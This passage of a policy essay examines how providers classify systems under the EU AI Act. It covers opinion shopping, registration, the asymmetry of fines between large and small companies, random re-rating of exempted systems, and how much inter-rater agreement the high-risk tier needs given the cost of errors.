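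Better evidence of opinion shopping comes from accounting. Clive Lennox estimated in 2000 that British companies received favourable audit reports more often than they would have if they had made the opposite choice about whether to keep their auditor. What would have happened is a statistical estimate, but the result fits companies' incentive to seek a favourable report.

The clearest results come from an experiment in Gujarat, India, that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that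 a factory met the limit, and their factories cut pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of its effect came from the repeat measurements. Pollution also has a true level that a second person can measure, whereas a second lawyer can only give another opinion on Article 6.

### Records, fines and second ratings

A provider that claims the exemption must keep a written assessment, but it can base this on the one favourable opinion and leave out the other two. Requiring it to list every opinion it asked for would make shopping for opinions riskier. Companies would object that legal advice is confidential, so a simpler version could require them to disclose only the number of advisers and their conclusions.

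The public register costs very little. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the Commission's proposal to abolish registration for exempted systems and require providers only to document their assessment. The Commission estimated that this would save €100 per company and at most €148,500 a year across the EU. The EU's data protection bodies objected that the change would undermine accountability and public trust, Taylor Wessing reports, and lawmakers kept a shorter form of registration. If one under-classified system costs €1 million, the register covers its cost by preventing one such error about every seven years.

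Fines affect large and small companies differently. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) objects that the Act sets fines at up to 7% of worldwide turnover, so income from unrelated businesses increases them. The 7% maximum is for prohibited practices. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would be about $8.5 billion for Microsoft, based on the $281.7 billion in annual revenue that Nagrath cites.

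For small companies, the maximum fine is whichever amount is lower. The CV company with €5 million in revenue could be fined at most €150,000, which is less than the lowest estimate of its first-year compliance costs. If it had a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €15,000. An authority could also order it to comply or stop selling the tool, which is probably a greater deterrent than the fine. Large companies have good reason to over-classify when in doubt, while small ones may gain from waiting until someone complains.

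Re-rating a random sample of systems would help with both mistakes. An authority could draw 200 exempted systems at random from the register, get the product facts from the providers and give them to raters who don't know which condition each provider claimed. If the raters disagreed with 30 of the labels, the authority could estimate the disagreement rate among all exempted systems at 15%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The authority couldn't get this estimate from complaints, because people complain mainly about systems that have already caused trouble.

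The authority should include some systems that providers classified as high-risk, so that it also finds over-classification. It could also give the same few cases to inspectors in two countries to see whether similar companies get different treatment because of where they are based.

### How much agreement is enough

Improving agreement is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. Suppose two lawyers classify 1,000 systems, 10% of which are high-risk. They would disagree on about 60 systems at an alpha of 0.667 and about 36 at 0.80. At least one lawyer is wrong in each disagreement, so the minimum average number of mistakes per lawyer falls from 30 to 18. If each mistake costs at least €0.25 million, the improvement could save €3 million, which would pay for a lot of training and worked examples.

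For the high-risk tier, agreement of 0.80 on a random sample of real products is a sensible target. Providers classify their systems alone, nobody checks most of the labels, and a label can determine whether a company spends hundreds of thousands of euros or an applicant gets legal protection. The Delft raters, who worked quickly from one-sentence descriptions, fell far short of this target.

The right standard also depends on the stakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are high-risk and each lawyer is right about 90% of them in either tier, with independent mistakes. Two such lawyers agree on 82% of systems, with a kappa of only 0.39. A cautious regulator might treat a system as high-risk if either lawyer says so:

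| | One lawyer decides | Either lawyer can choose high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems missed | 10 | 1 |
| Other systems over-classified | 90 | 171 |
| Total cost if each miss costs €1 million | €32.5 million | €43.8 million |
| Total cost if each miss costs €10 million | €122.5 million | €52.8 million |

Caution makes things worse in the third row and much better in the last, although the lawyers agree equally often in both. When two equally accurate lawyers disagree, their opinions cancel out, and the probability that the system is high-risk returns to its initial 10%. That is below the 20% cut-off for a €1 million mistake but above the cut-off of about 2% for a €10 million one. For the same reason, it can make sense for AI developers to apply safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

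Regulators can accept less agreement where mistakes are easy to reverse. If a provider wrongly decides that its chatbot doesn't need to tell users they are talking to a machine, it can add a notice in the next update, so an alpha of about 0.67 may be enough. A shop can repay some of the wages that employees lost through a faulty shift planner. Rejected job applicants are harder to help, because two years later the employer may have deleted their applications and filled the jobs. A developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it for anyone to download, so no agreement score is high enough to replace a second independent rating before release.

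Where the disagreements occur also matters. Suppose two lawyers agree on 900 of 1,000 systems. If the other 100 are scattered across every type of product, any provider could get a wrong label, and no single clarification would help much. But if all 100 are hiring tools that suggest extra job requirements, one ruling on that feature could settle most of the disputes.

Overall agreement is 90% in both cases, so a regulator needs a separate agreement score for each type of product. A low score for one small category is acceptable for a while if the regulator names the category publicly and gives its providers an official classification before they start selling. Without that classification, the companies whose products are hardest to classify are the most likely to find a lawyer who will call those products exempt.
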